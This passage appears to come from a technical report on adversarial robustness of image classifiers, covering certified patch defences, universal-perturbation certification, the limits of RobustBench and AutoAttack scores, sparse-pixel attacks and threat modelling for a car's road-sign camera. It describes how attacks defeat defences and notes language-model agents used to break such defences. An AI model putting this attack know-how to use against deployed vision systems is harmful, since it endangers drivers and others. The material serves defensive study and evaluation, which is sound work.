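The defender first chooses a set of square masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, a mask width of p + s − 1 is enough. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image and a 6×6 grid of masks, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide.

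The defence first classifies the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each mask that produced a minority label by keeping that mask in place and adding every mask in turn as a second one. It accepts the minority label only if all of these predictions match it. If no minority label passes, the defence returns the majority label.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and only the third of four masks covers the patch. With one mask applied at a time, the predictions are "cat", "cat", "dog" and "fox". The third mask hides the patch, so adding any second mask still gives "dog", and the defence accepts that label. The fourth mask leaves the patch visible. Adding the third mask then covers the patch and changes the label to "dog", so the defence rejects "fox".

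The proof needs one condition, which the defender can check on the clean image: the classifier must give the correct label under every pair of masks. If it does, the defence can't return a wrong label for the attacked image by any of the three routes:

- All first-round labels can't agree on a wrong label, because the mask that covers the patch gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct label.
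- A wrong majority label can't win by default, because the correct label is then in the minority and passes the second round.

The table gives results for a vision transformer on ImageNet. Without the defence, its clean accuracy is 84.8%.

| Patch size | Share of the image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 22×22 | 1% | 66.4% |
| 32×32 | 2% | 62.1% |
| 39×39 | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 46.1% |
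| 112×112 | 25% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy with the defence was still about 84% for patches of up to 3% of the image. The best earlier certified defence had 26.0% accuracy against a 2% patch and only 54.6% clean accuracy.

With 36 masks, the defence took 672 milliseconds per image, far too long to check every frame from a car camera. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some video frames, or running the masked predictions in parallel on several graphics processors.

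### Why the changes must form one region of limited size

The defender has to guess the size of the patch in advance. If the guess is too low, the proof no longer holds, because there may be no mask that covers the whole patch. Overestimating is safer. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the real area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy fell gradually.

Certified accuracy falls further when the attacker can vary the patch's shape or use more than one patch. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, it was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each.

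Even for two patches, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than what adversarial training achieved in *Sparse-PGD*, where a model trained on patches kept 35.8% accuracy under two 10×10 patches. The certified figure is for larger patches and 1,000 classes rather than an easier set of 100, and it holds against every attack in the budget. Part of the difference may come from the stronger network used with PatchCleanser.

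The number of cases to check rises quickly with the number of patches. Two patches require a pair of masks in each round, so certification must cover combinations of four masks. With a grid of 36 masks, there are nearly 59,000 ways to choose four different ones.

The approach fails completely against scattered dots. If 2,509 dots are spread evenly over the image, neighbouring dots are only four or five pixels apart, so square masks that covered them all would hide almost the entire picture. Single-pixel masks would hide only 5% of it, but the defender doesn't know where the dots are, and there are too many possible arrangements to try.

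### Faster and more specialised patch defences

According to *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), many of the stronger patch defences need 10 to 100 times as much computing as an undefended model. The PatchCURE defence runs the first part of the network only once. In that part, as in PatchGuard, a patch can corrupt only some of the internal values. The defence then applies double masking to the internal values and repeats only the remaining, smaller part of the network.

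Moving the boundary between the two parts trades accuracy for speed. The fastest version runs at about the speed of an undefended model, and its certified accuracy is more than 18 percentage points higher than earlier fast defences achieved. The most robust version is as slow as PatchCleanser, which is a special case of the same design.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, with a single round of masking. The defence places the masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none.

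However, the paper's four theorems concern the number and placement of the masks, and none proves that this vote gives the correct label. Suppose that the prediction is correct under seven masks, the six that cover the patch and one other, and is wrongly "cat" under all the rest. No label then appears exactly six times, so the defence returns "cat". Until someone proves that an attacker can't cause this, the 75.5% remains an unproven claim.

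The claimed reduction in computation is also doubtful at these settings. By the paper's formula, a 2% patch requires more than 1,000 masks, each with its own prediction. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666 predictions, one for each distinct pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself.

Results on ImageNet may not carry over to traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could certify only 4.8% of the test images. With a smaller network the figure was 1.7%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified. A single mask can hide the digits on a sign, and without them a limit of 30 looks the same as a limit of 80.

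Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with the masks placed mostly near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. The proof still holds because the defence is unchanged. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy under the defence was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 without it.

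Under an actual patch attack, the defended ResNet-50 labelled 85.7% of the signs correctly. But the attack was computed for the undefended network, so one designed for the defended network might lower accuracy further. The certificate guarantees at least 60.0% accuracy on these 2,000 test images, but it doesn't cover stickers larger than the assumed size. All the patches were digital.

In a deployed system, an incoming image may already contain a patch, and its true label is unknown. PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and the true label, so an operator can't use it to determine which incoming images are safe. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this case using predictions made with up to four masks applied at a time. It distinguishes certified detection, which guarantees a warning, from certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label. Detection is easier to prove. In one comparison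 on ImageNet, a detection method called Minority Reports reached 74.3% against a 2% patch. However, an attacker can make a detection system raise alarms constantly, and a driverless car has no one to take over when it does.

### Bounds for one pattern on many images

All the certificates so far treat each image separately. A proof can give a higher bound by using the fact that a universal attacker must apply the same pattern to every image.

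Suppose again that an attacker can make the classifier get each of two images wrong separately, but not both with the same perturbation. The per-image certified accuracy is 0%, but accuracy under any universal perturbation is at least 50%. The proof limits how many images can fail together, but doesn't identify which one will still be classified correctly.

A verifier can find this bound only by treating the perturbation as the same unknown for both images. Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced a verifier that does this with mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both continuous quantities, such as pixel changes, and whole numbers, such as a count of mislabelled images. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) describes this work and uses newer verifiers that give tighter bounds.

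Xu and Singh calculate the lowest possible accuracy for groups of five images and average it over the whole test set. In effect, this lets the attacker use a different pattern for each group. A truly universal attacker must use one pattern for the whole set, so the average is still a valid lower bound on accuracy under a universal attack, though it may be well below the actual accuracy.

### CITRUS and the price of certified training

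Certified training often relies on interval bounds. The method starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input, then calculates the range of every value in each later layer. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the true class at the last layer is above the highest possible score of every other class.

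These ranges are often too wide because the calculation treats related values as independent. If a network computes a − a through two separate units, the result is always 0, but when a can vary by 0.2, the interval method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Training a network to pass a test based on such wide ranges lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The SABR method reduces this drop in accuracy by finding an adversarial example and then calculating the ranges only in a small box around it.

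Xu and Singh's method, CITRUS, adapts SABR to universal attacks. It computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, adds it to all the other images, and trains on a small box around each result. It doesn't add a perturbation to the image it was computed for, because a perturbation that works on only one image is no use to a universal attacker. The computing time grows with the square of the batch size.

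The small boxes don't cover every allowed perturbation, so training with them doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running the verifier on the trained network. The table compares CITRUS with the best result from three earlier certified training methods, IBP, SABR and TAPS. The budget is the most each pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

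| Data and budget | Clean accuracy, CITRUS | Clean accuracy, best earlier | Certified universal accuracy, CITRUS | Certified universal accuracy, best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.27% | 99.23% | 98.41% | 98.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.04% | 98.75% | 95.61% | 95.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.45% | 79.76% | 66.98% | 66.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12% | 52.82% | 39.88% | 41.57% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62% | 28.98% | 26.27% | 24.71% |

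The largest gain in clean accuracy is 10.3 percentage points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In that test, CITRUS had slightly lower certified accuracy than SABR, so part of the gain came from weakening the guarantee. When Xu and Singh included each image's own perturbation in training, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from leaving that perturbation out.

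A clean accuracy of 63% is still poor for CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks reach about 95%. Xu and Singh also verified a network trained with Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training. It had a clean accuracy of 94.28% but a certified universal accuracy of 0.87% at 8/255. In Shafahi and colleagues' test, a network trained this way kept 91.8% accuracy under a universal pattern of the same size. The true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between these two figures, and a tighter verifier or a stronger attack would narrow the range.

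All of these universal certificates cover faint changes to every pixel of a small image. Saturated dots change pixel values by up to the full range, far beyond the budgets in the table. Xu and Singh also warn that a universal guarantee can give a false sense of security where attacks on single images are feasible. Only the per-image certificates apply to a classifier that accepts uploaded files.

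## Why a high benchmark score does not show resistance to attack

Few image classifiers have a certificate, so developers usually judge robustness by accuracy under simulated attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking that both Bunzel and Räber's team used, collects these results for many models. Two models in its top ten lose nearly all their accuracy when an attacker can change 20 pixels freely. Their rank is based on resistance to a different kind of change.

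### What RobustBench measures

In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and found that it was often unclear which defences worked. They therefore run the same attacks on every model in the ranking, with the same limit on how much an image can be changed. The l-infinity limit is 8/255 per value on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small images in 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The l2 limit is 0.5 on the two CIFAR collections. The simulated attacker has the model's weights and attacks each image separately.

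The ranking excludes three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are zero (for example, because they round the pixel values), those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every image. These designs often defeat gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust, and no standard attack works reliably against them. Many defences that clean the image before classification are of these kinds, so the ranking is no evidence of their robustness.

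### How AutoAttack works

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. Each one tries only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
2. The same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.
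4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs.

The second attack is included because the first attack's gradient can become zero. If a model gives the true class a score of 3, the next class 1 and a third class 0, softmax gives the true class a probability of 84%. Multiplying all the scores by 20 doesn't change any label, so every adversarial example still works. But the probability becomes so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which the first attack uses, becomes zero. The second attack's loss divides the true class's lead over the next class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This ratio is 2/3 before the multiplication and 40/60, which is also 2/3, after it, so the search still has a gradient to follow.

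In the documentation for the RobustBench software, Croce and colleagues test an adversarially trained model from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model labels 46 of them (92%) correctly before any attack and 29 (58%) after a plain PGD attack. AutoAttack's first search leaves 27 correct and its second leaves 26, so robust accuracy is 52%. On the full test set, with all four AutoAttack attacks, robust accuracy is 59.53%.

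AutoAttack raises a warning when its result may be unreliable. RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest robust accuracy from any of them in a separate column.

### The ranking in 2026

These are the most robust models in copies of the tables from April and May 2026, in percent:

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
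| CIFAR-10, l2 of 0.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Ordinary models score 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these budgets. The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 comes from a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The l-infinity tables list no models from after 2024, so they may not include the best current models.

### The same models with 20 changed pixels

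*Sparse-PGD* tests sparse-trained models with Sparse-AutoAttack, a combined test that adapts AutoAttack's design to attacks limited in how many pixels they can change. It includes two versions of the Sparse-PGD attack. One adjusts the colour changes stored for every pixel, including pixels it isn't currently using, which helps it explore. The other adjusts only the pixels in use, so it follows the model's actual response more closely. Random search then finds successful attacks on some of the images where the gradients are misleading.

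Several of the tested models also appear on RobustBench. The table shows, in percent, their robust accuracy within the budget they were trained for and their accuracy when an attacker may change 10 or 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels.

| Training budget and network | Clean accuracy | RobustBench score, own budget | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 92.4 | 67.3 | 22.6 | 5.9 |
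| 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 (2024) | 92.2 | 67.7 | 23.7 | 6.1 |
| 8/255, PreActResNet-18 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| 8/255, ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| l2 of 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 95.2 | 83.7 | 43.1 | 10.2 |
| l2 of 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 91.8 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 14.1 |
| l1 of 12, PreActResNet-18 | 80.7 | not listed | 45.9 | 16.9 |
| None, ResNet-18 | 93.9 | not listed | 0.5 | 0.0 |

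The model in the first row ranks tenth for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It labels 67.3% of the images correctly under AutoAttack but 5.9% when the attacker may change 20 pixels, which is less than the 10% expected from random guessing.

Among the four models trained against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, a higher RobustBench score didn't mean more resistance to sparse changes. The lowest-scoring model did best at both ten and 20 pixels, although the differences are small. Adversarial training against other kinds of changes still helps, since the network without it kept no more than 0.5% accuracy. Training for l1 or l2 helped more than training for l-infinity, especially at ten pixels. But the best of these models kept only 16.9% accuracy at 20 pixels, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on sparse attacks.

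Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack here too. Against the model in the first row, with the same limit of 20 pixels, the older attack SparseFool left 49.4% of images correctly classified, SAIF left 38.5%, and Sparse-RS alone left 6.7%. A developer who tested only with SparseFool would have reported a robust accuracy eight times too high.

A simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs can resist faint changes to a whole image but not large changes to a few pixels. Suppose the true class leads by 1. Changing every colour value by 8/255 can reduce this lead by at most 8/255 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the classifier is safe if that sum is below about 32. Changing 20 pixels means changing 60 colour values by up to 1 each, which can reduce the lead by as much as the sum of the 60 largest absolute values. If the full sum is close to 32 and all 3,072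 weights are the same size, those 60 add up to about 0.62, and the classifier is still safe. But if the 60 largest are twice the average size, they add up to about 1.25, and the attack can succeed. Resistance to faint changes limits the full sum but not how much of it belongs to a few pixels. Deep networks are more complicated, but they also rely on some pixels more than others.

A figure of 5.9% means that the test offers almost no assurance against one fixed 20-pixel pattern. It doesn't mean that such a pattern would fool the model on 94% of images, because *Sparse-PGD* computed each of these perturbations for a single image. How often Kuvshinova and colleagues' pattern would fool an ImageNet model trained for 4/255 remains unknown.

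### What a robust accuracy guarantees

A model's true robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a budget for each image. That attacker could also use the same perturbation on every image, so no universal attack within the same budget can push accuracy below the true robust accuracy. For example, if a model's true robust accuracy were 73% when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, any universal attack within that limit would leave accuracy on the same test images at 73% or higher.

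The guarantee doesn't cover patterns outside S. For example, twenty saturated pixels on a CIFAR-10 image have an l1 size of at most 60, while a change of 8/255 to every value has an l1 size of about 96. The sparse perturbation can be smaller in total, but each of its values can change by up to about 32 times as much as the l-infinity budget allows. That puts it outside the budget, so r(S) gives no lower limit on accuracy under it.

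A published robust accuracy doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy against universal patterns, even those within S, because it is only an upper bound on r(S). Croce and colleagues note that computing r(S) exactly is generally infeasible. Suppose r(S) is 40%, but the tester's attacks leave 60% of the images correctly classified. A universal pattern in S could then reduce accuracy to 50%, which is below the reported 60% even though u(S) is still at least r(S).

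Certification removes this doubt, but certified models sometimes have low clean accuracy. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Why fooling rates and robust accuracies are not comparable

The highest fooling rate in Kuvshinova and colleagues' main experiment was 94.8%, and the best robust accuracy for ImageNet is 59.68%. These figures don't show that a robust model would lower the attacker's success rate from about 95% to 40%, because they come from different kinds of attack. Kuvshinova and colleagues applied one pattern to all images, changing about 5% of the pixels by up to the full range. The robust accuracy test attacked each image separately, changing every pixel by at most 4/255.

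The numbers also measure different things. Under AutoAttack, the robust model gets 40.3% of images wrong, including the 21.4% that it already gets wrong without an attack. The attack therefore causes errors on about 24% of the images that the model first labels correctly. A fooling rate counts changed labels, whether or not they were correct, so it doesn't determine accuracy under the pattern. With a clean accuracy of 80% and a fooling rate of 30%, that accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if every changed label had been correct, to 90%, if the pattern corrected all of the model's existing mistakes.

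To compare the two attacks, a tester would have to use the same model, images and budget for both and report accuracy against the true labels each time.

### Fog and artificial images

A model can also fail on changes that no attacker designed. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models trained for the l-infinity budget classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all types of image degradation in the CIFAR-10 test. On ImageNet, however, one adversarially trained network averaged 36.09% accuracy on degraded photographs, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

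In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust ImageNet models sort images into classes as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust models to favour different classes. Ten people chose between the two classes for each picture. The four models used to make the pictures agreed with the participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make them disagree with another model.

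The average over all pairs of models in that result had to be 50%, because when two models disagree about a choice between two classes, exactly one of them matches each person's answer. The result shows only that none of the four models was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other RobustBench models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A model can thus have high robust accuracy and still divide the classes differently from how people do.

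### Scores that fell under a stronger attack

A score can be wrong even for the budget it refers to, usually because of gradient masking, which made the Hyperprior compressor look robust. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how common gradient masking was. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that they got past seven defences published at one conference that year. In 2020, other researchers ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

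By 2020, many developers had begun to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues (2020) examined several of these defences and broke many of them with new attacks. An adaptive test by a defence's own developers is better than none, but it doesn't prove that the defence is robust, because the developers may overlook a weakness that an outsider would look for.

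Some of these failures appear near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after extra runs that included 30 restarts of AutoAttack's random search. An adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of a different model with the same defence to 0.16%.

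Some recent entries add a component to a network that is already robust. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in the network's internal values around their average, which creates flat stretches where an attack has no gradient to use. The stronger attack takes its gradients from a smoother replacement for this component, much as Räber and colleagues did with the compressors. The Neural ODE entry adds a layer that solves a differential equation, and the stronger attack on it includes perturbations computed on the network without that layer. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate CIFAR-100 table.

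| Added component and network | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

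Each component seemed to raise its network's robustness by 1.0 to 4.7 percentage points under AutoAttack, but the whole gain disappeared under the stronger attack. The first MeanSparse entry would rank first on CIFAR-10 with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but its score of 73.10% under the stronger attack puts it below the network it was meant to improve. These results remove the evidence that the components help, but they don't prove that the components do harm, because the networks alone haven't been tested against an equally tailored attack.

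AutoAttack gave a warning for the Neural ODE entry but for none of the three MeanSparse entries. A developer who took the lack of a warning as confirmation of the scores would have been misled. Corrected scores can also take time to reach other work. A MeanSparse model for ImageNet now has a robust accuracy of 58.92% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. Bunzel's comparison gives the most robust ImageNet model a robust accuracy of 62.1% and a clean accuracy of 78.8%. This is probably the same model, with its robust accuracy from before the stronger attack.

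Later work has found more weaknesses in the standard tests. Talluri cites a 2025 paper that found gradient masking in TRADES for some training settings, and an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Another 2025 paper describes an attack that broke defences that clean images with a diffusion model, including versions that take a majority vote over several cleaned copies. The attack computed the gradients correctly and sampled the defence's random choices often enough. Certificates also depend on correct software, and researchers who built a test for verifiers found bugs in three established ones.

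### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason most defences face few of them. Software agents based on language models could change that. AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well such agents can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. According to Talluri's summary, the best agent succeeded on 75% of tasks written as exercises but only 13% of real defence implementations. With a stronger language model, the rates were 54% on the exercises and 21% on the real implementations.

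The stronger model did worse on the exercises but better on the real defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences. The rankings that this benchmark might help to correct have the same problem. Research code is harder to attack partly because it uses complicated libraries and depends on particular software versions.

Agents have become much better at programming since those tests, so the 21% figure is out of date. Even at that rate, an agent could cheaply test every new defence and pass the ones it couldn't break on to human experts. An attacker could use the same agent against a deployed model, which makes it riskier to rely on a defence just because nobody has bothered to break it yet.

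### How l1 attacks spread their changes

A test with an l1 budget can't stand in for a test with a pixel limit, even though training for an l1 budget gave the best sparse robustness among the models that weren't trained on sparse attacks. An l1 budget limits only the total change, which an attacker can concentrate on a few values or spread over many.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much l1 attacks depend on large changes to single values. They kept the l1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and added a cap on the change to any one value. They then ran three established attacks with different caps on six combinations of ordinary model and image collection. To measure how widely a perturbation e spreads, they used its effective support,

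S = ‖e‖₁² / ‖e‖₂².

S equals n if e changes n values by the same amount, and is close to 1 if nearly all the change falls on one value.

In all 18 settings, a cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each colour value preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, with a median of 97%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, while the effective support, a measure of how widely the changes are spread, nearly tripled. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of correctly classified images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. With that cap, an attacker has to change at least 1,275 colour values to use the whole budget, compared with at least 20 without it.

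An attack's success under an l1 budget is thus weak evidence about sparse attacks, at least for ordinary models, because the perturbation may change many pixels slightly. A perturbation capped at 4/255 fits within RobustBench's l-infinity budget for ImageNet. How much the cap weakened the attacks varied more among adversarially trained models, and Shirian and colleagues conclude that no single cap suits all models.

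Two other results show how easily a test can understate an attack's strength. One attack on a vision transformer succeeded on 67.25% of images when its perturbations were capped, but on only 63.50% when they weren't. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search evidently missed more effective perturbations. Shirian and colleagues also tried clipping finished perturbations to the cap instead of applying the cap throughout the search. This lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, so a tester who clipped only at the end could mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one.

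### What fixed benchmarks have achieved

The rankings are still useful. Before RobustBench, developers could choose a weak attack, a generous budget or both, so their claims were hard to compare. According to Croce and colleagues, two earlier competitions recorded only the best defences at their deadlines. An earlier website relied entirely on outside researchers, who tested its listed defences too rarely. With a fixed test, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04%, for an influential adversarial training method published in 2018, to 73.71% in 2024. Such a large gain on the same images and budget is good evidence that training methods improved.

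AutoAttack also seems fairly accurate for models that rely on adversarial training alone. MALT, a later attack, lowered the scores of two such CIFAR-100 models on RobustBench by only 0.01 and 0.06 percentage points. The large corrections in the table above are all for models with added components. The ranking of two adversarially trained models at the same l-infinity budget is therefore reasonably trustworthy, unless their scores are very close.

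Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small perturbations of this kind necessary but not sufficient. Developers go wrong when they cite the score as evidence that a product resists attack in general, because a real attacker isn't bound by the benchmark's limit on perturbation size.

### Tests over several budgets

Testing each model against several kinds of perturbation is an obvious improvement. MultiRobustBench (2023), which Talluri describes, tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved from model to model, but in the worst case, every model did worse than random guessing. Talluri's testing software, AUTO-ART, covers l1, l2 and l-infinity budgets as well as changes such as rotation. In its tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

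The tenth-ranked CIFAR-10 model shows why the average can mislead. Its robust accuracy is 67.3% against faint changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and 5.9% against sparse changes to 20 pixels, an average of 36.6%. An attacker who can choose either attack would pick the sparse one, so accuracy against that attacker is at most 5.9%. It may be lower, because the model could mislabel some of the remaining images under the faint attack. A fair summary counts an image as safe only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in the test.

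This stricter count depends heavily on the strongest setting in the list. If one attack is allowed to make the picture unrecognisable, every model fails, and the result no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones. The result of MultiRobustBench may partly reflect how strong its strongest attacks were. Testing also takes a long time. In *Sparse-PGD*, running Sparse-AutoAttack on 1,000 small images, with a single limit on how many pixels could change, took 148 minutes on a graphics card. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about a day.

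Testing more types of attack still doesn't guarantee resistance to the types a benchmark omits. Adding an attack with a limit on the number of changed pixels would have revealed the tenth-ranked model's weakness. But without a patch attack, the benchmark would not have shown how badly the sparse-trained ImageNet-100 model does when the changed pixels form squares.

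## Designing, testing and releasing a vision system under this threat

No benchmark covers every kind of perturbation, so a developer has to choose tests that match what an attacker could do to the product. For example, a car might have a front camera that reads road signs. Software finds each sign in the picture, cuts it out, resizes it to 224×224 pixels and passes it to a classifier. The car shows the result to the driver and uses it to limit its speed. The manufacturer also runs a map service that uses the same classifier on drivers' uploaded photographs of signs.

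### A budget for each point of access

An attacker on the street can change the sign. If the sign is 60 cm wide and fills the cropped image, and passers-by would ignore a sticker of up to 10×10 cm, the sticker can cover 2.8% of the crop, a square about 37 pixels wide. The software resizes every sign to the same width, so this share stays the same as the car approaches, although a distant sticker has less detail. The attacker could also use a long thin sticker or divide the area between two stickers. A reasonable budget is one or two rectangles that cover up to 3% of the sign in total, in printable colours.

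Someone with physical access to the car, such as a workshop employee, can put a film with dots on the camera lens. Each dot appears in the image as a wide, faint blur, so the attack budget should limit the number, size and opacity of the dots rather than the number of changed pixels.

An attacker who breaks into the link between the camera and the computer can replace the whole image, so no perturbation budget makes sense. The remedy is ordinary computer security. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a code for each frame, and the computer rejects any frame whose code doesn't match. This doesn't stop attacks that use stickers, because the camera also calculates a valid code for a picture of an altered sign.

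The codes don't protect the map service either, since the attacker supplies the file and can scatter dots over it, choosing them separately for each photograph. The developer might test changes to 0.25%, 1% and 5% of the pixels, assuming a person could still read the sign.

| What the attacker can alter | Budget to test | Main defences | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign | One or two rectangles, 3% of the sign | Training on patches or masking, several frames, map data | Larger stickers, covered signs, real signs in the wrong place |
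| The lens | A few translucent dots, or plain coloured film | Sealed housing, a check for marks that never move | Very faint film, tampering before delivery |
| The camera link | No meaningful limit | A code on every frame | A stolen key or a compromised camera |
| An uploaded file | 0.25%, 1% and 5% of pixels, chosen for each photograph | Training on sparse attacks, human checks | Failure at 5%, where no certificate is available |

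A defence can suit one point of access and not another. A small median filter may be worth testing on the map service, but it would do little in the car, because removing a 37-pixel sticker takes a 53×53-pixel window.

### Several frames

A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, so the system can take a majority vote of the classifier's outputs. If a sticker fools the classifier in each frame independently with probability 30%, a vote over five frames is wrong 16% of the time. If the probability is 60%, the vote is wrong 68% of the time, so voting helps the attacker.

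Frames of the same sign are not independent, though. The sticker might fool 90% of frames on every third approach, when the light is right, and none on the others. It would still fool 30% of frames on average, but the vote would be wrong on 33% of approaches, so voting would gain nothing. Fernandez and colleagues' simulated patches produced the intended kind of answer in more than three-quarters of frames on the models they were made for, and a vote would do little against attacks that consistent. Frames taken at different distances and angles should be more useful than consecutive ones, because their errors are less likely to coincide.

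### A second kind of sensor

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so it can detect an octagonal plate beside the road whatever the colours of a sticker on it. This helps if an attacker tries to hide a stop sign. It helps much less with speed limits, because 30 and 80 signs have the same shape.

The result also depends on how the car combines the two sensors. If a sticker hides the sign from the camera on half of all approaches, and the lidar independently misses it on 10%, a car that accepts a sign from either sensor misses it 5% of the time. A car that requires both misses it 55% of the time. Accepting a sign from either sensor protects better against hidden signs but makes signs easier to fake, since the attacker has to fool only one sensor.

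Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of attacks on robots and vehicles lists the fragility of systems that combine sensors among the field's overlooked challenges. Each sensor also has its own weaknesses, including vulnerability to spoofing (feeding it false signals) and jamming. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder only if the attacker can't disturb both with one action.

### Map data

A speed limit stored in map data doesn't depend on how the sign looks. Of the safeguards considered here, only map data can catch a genuine sign that the classifier reads correctly but someone has put up in the wrong place. But maps are often wrong at roadworks, and a small positioning error can match the car to a parallel road with a different limit.

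The car also needs a rule for when the camera and the map disagree about the speed limit. If the camera reads 30 and the map has 120, choosing the lower limit lets an attacker slow motorway traffic with one false sign. Always choosing the map would make the camera pointless. Reducing speed gradually and alerting the driver limits the harm whether the camera or the map is wrong.

The map in this example has a more serious flaw, because the manufacturer's map service uses the same classifier as the car. If a sticker makes the car's classifier mistake an 80 sign for a 30, the map service will make the same mistake on uploaded photographs of that sign, and the map will eventually show 30 too. The map is independent of the camera only if it comes from road authorities' records or from pictures that people have checked.

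### Models of different design

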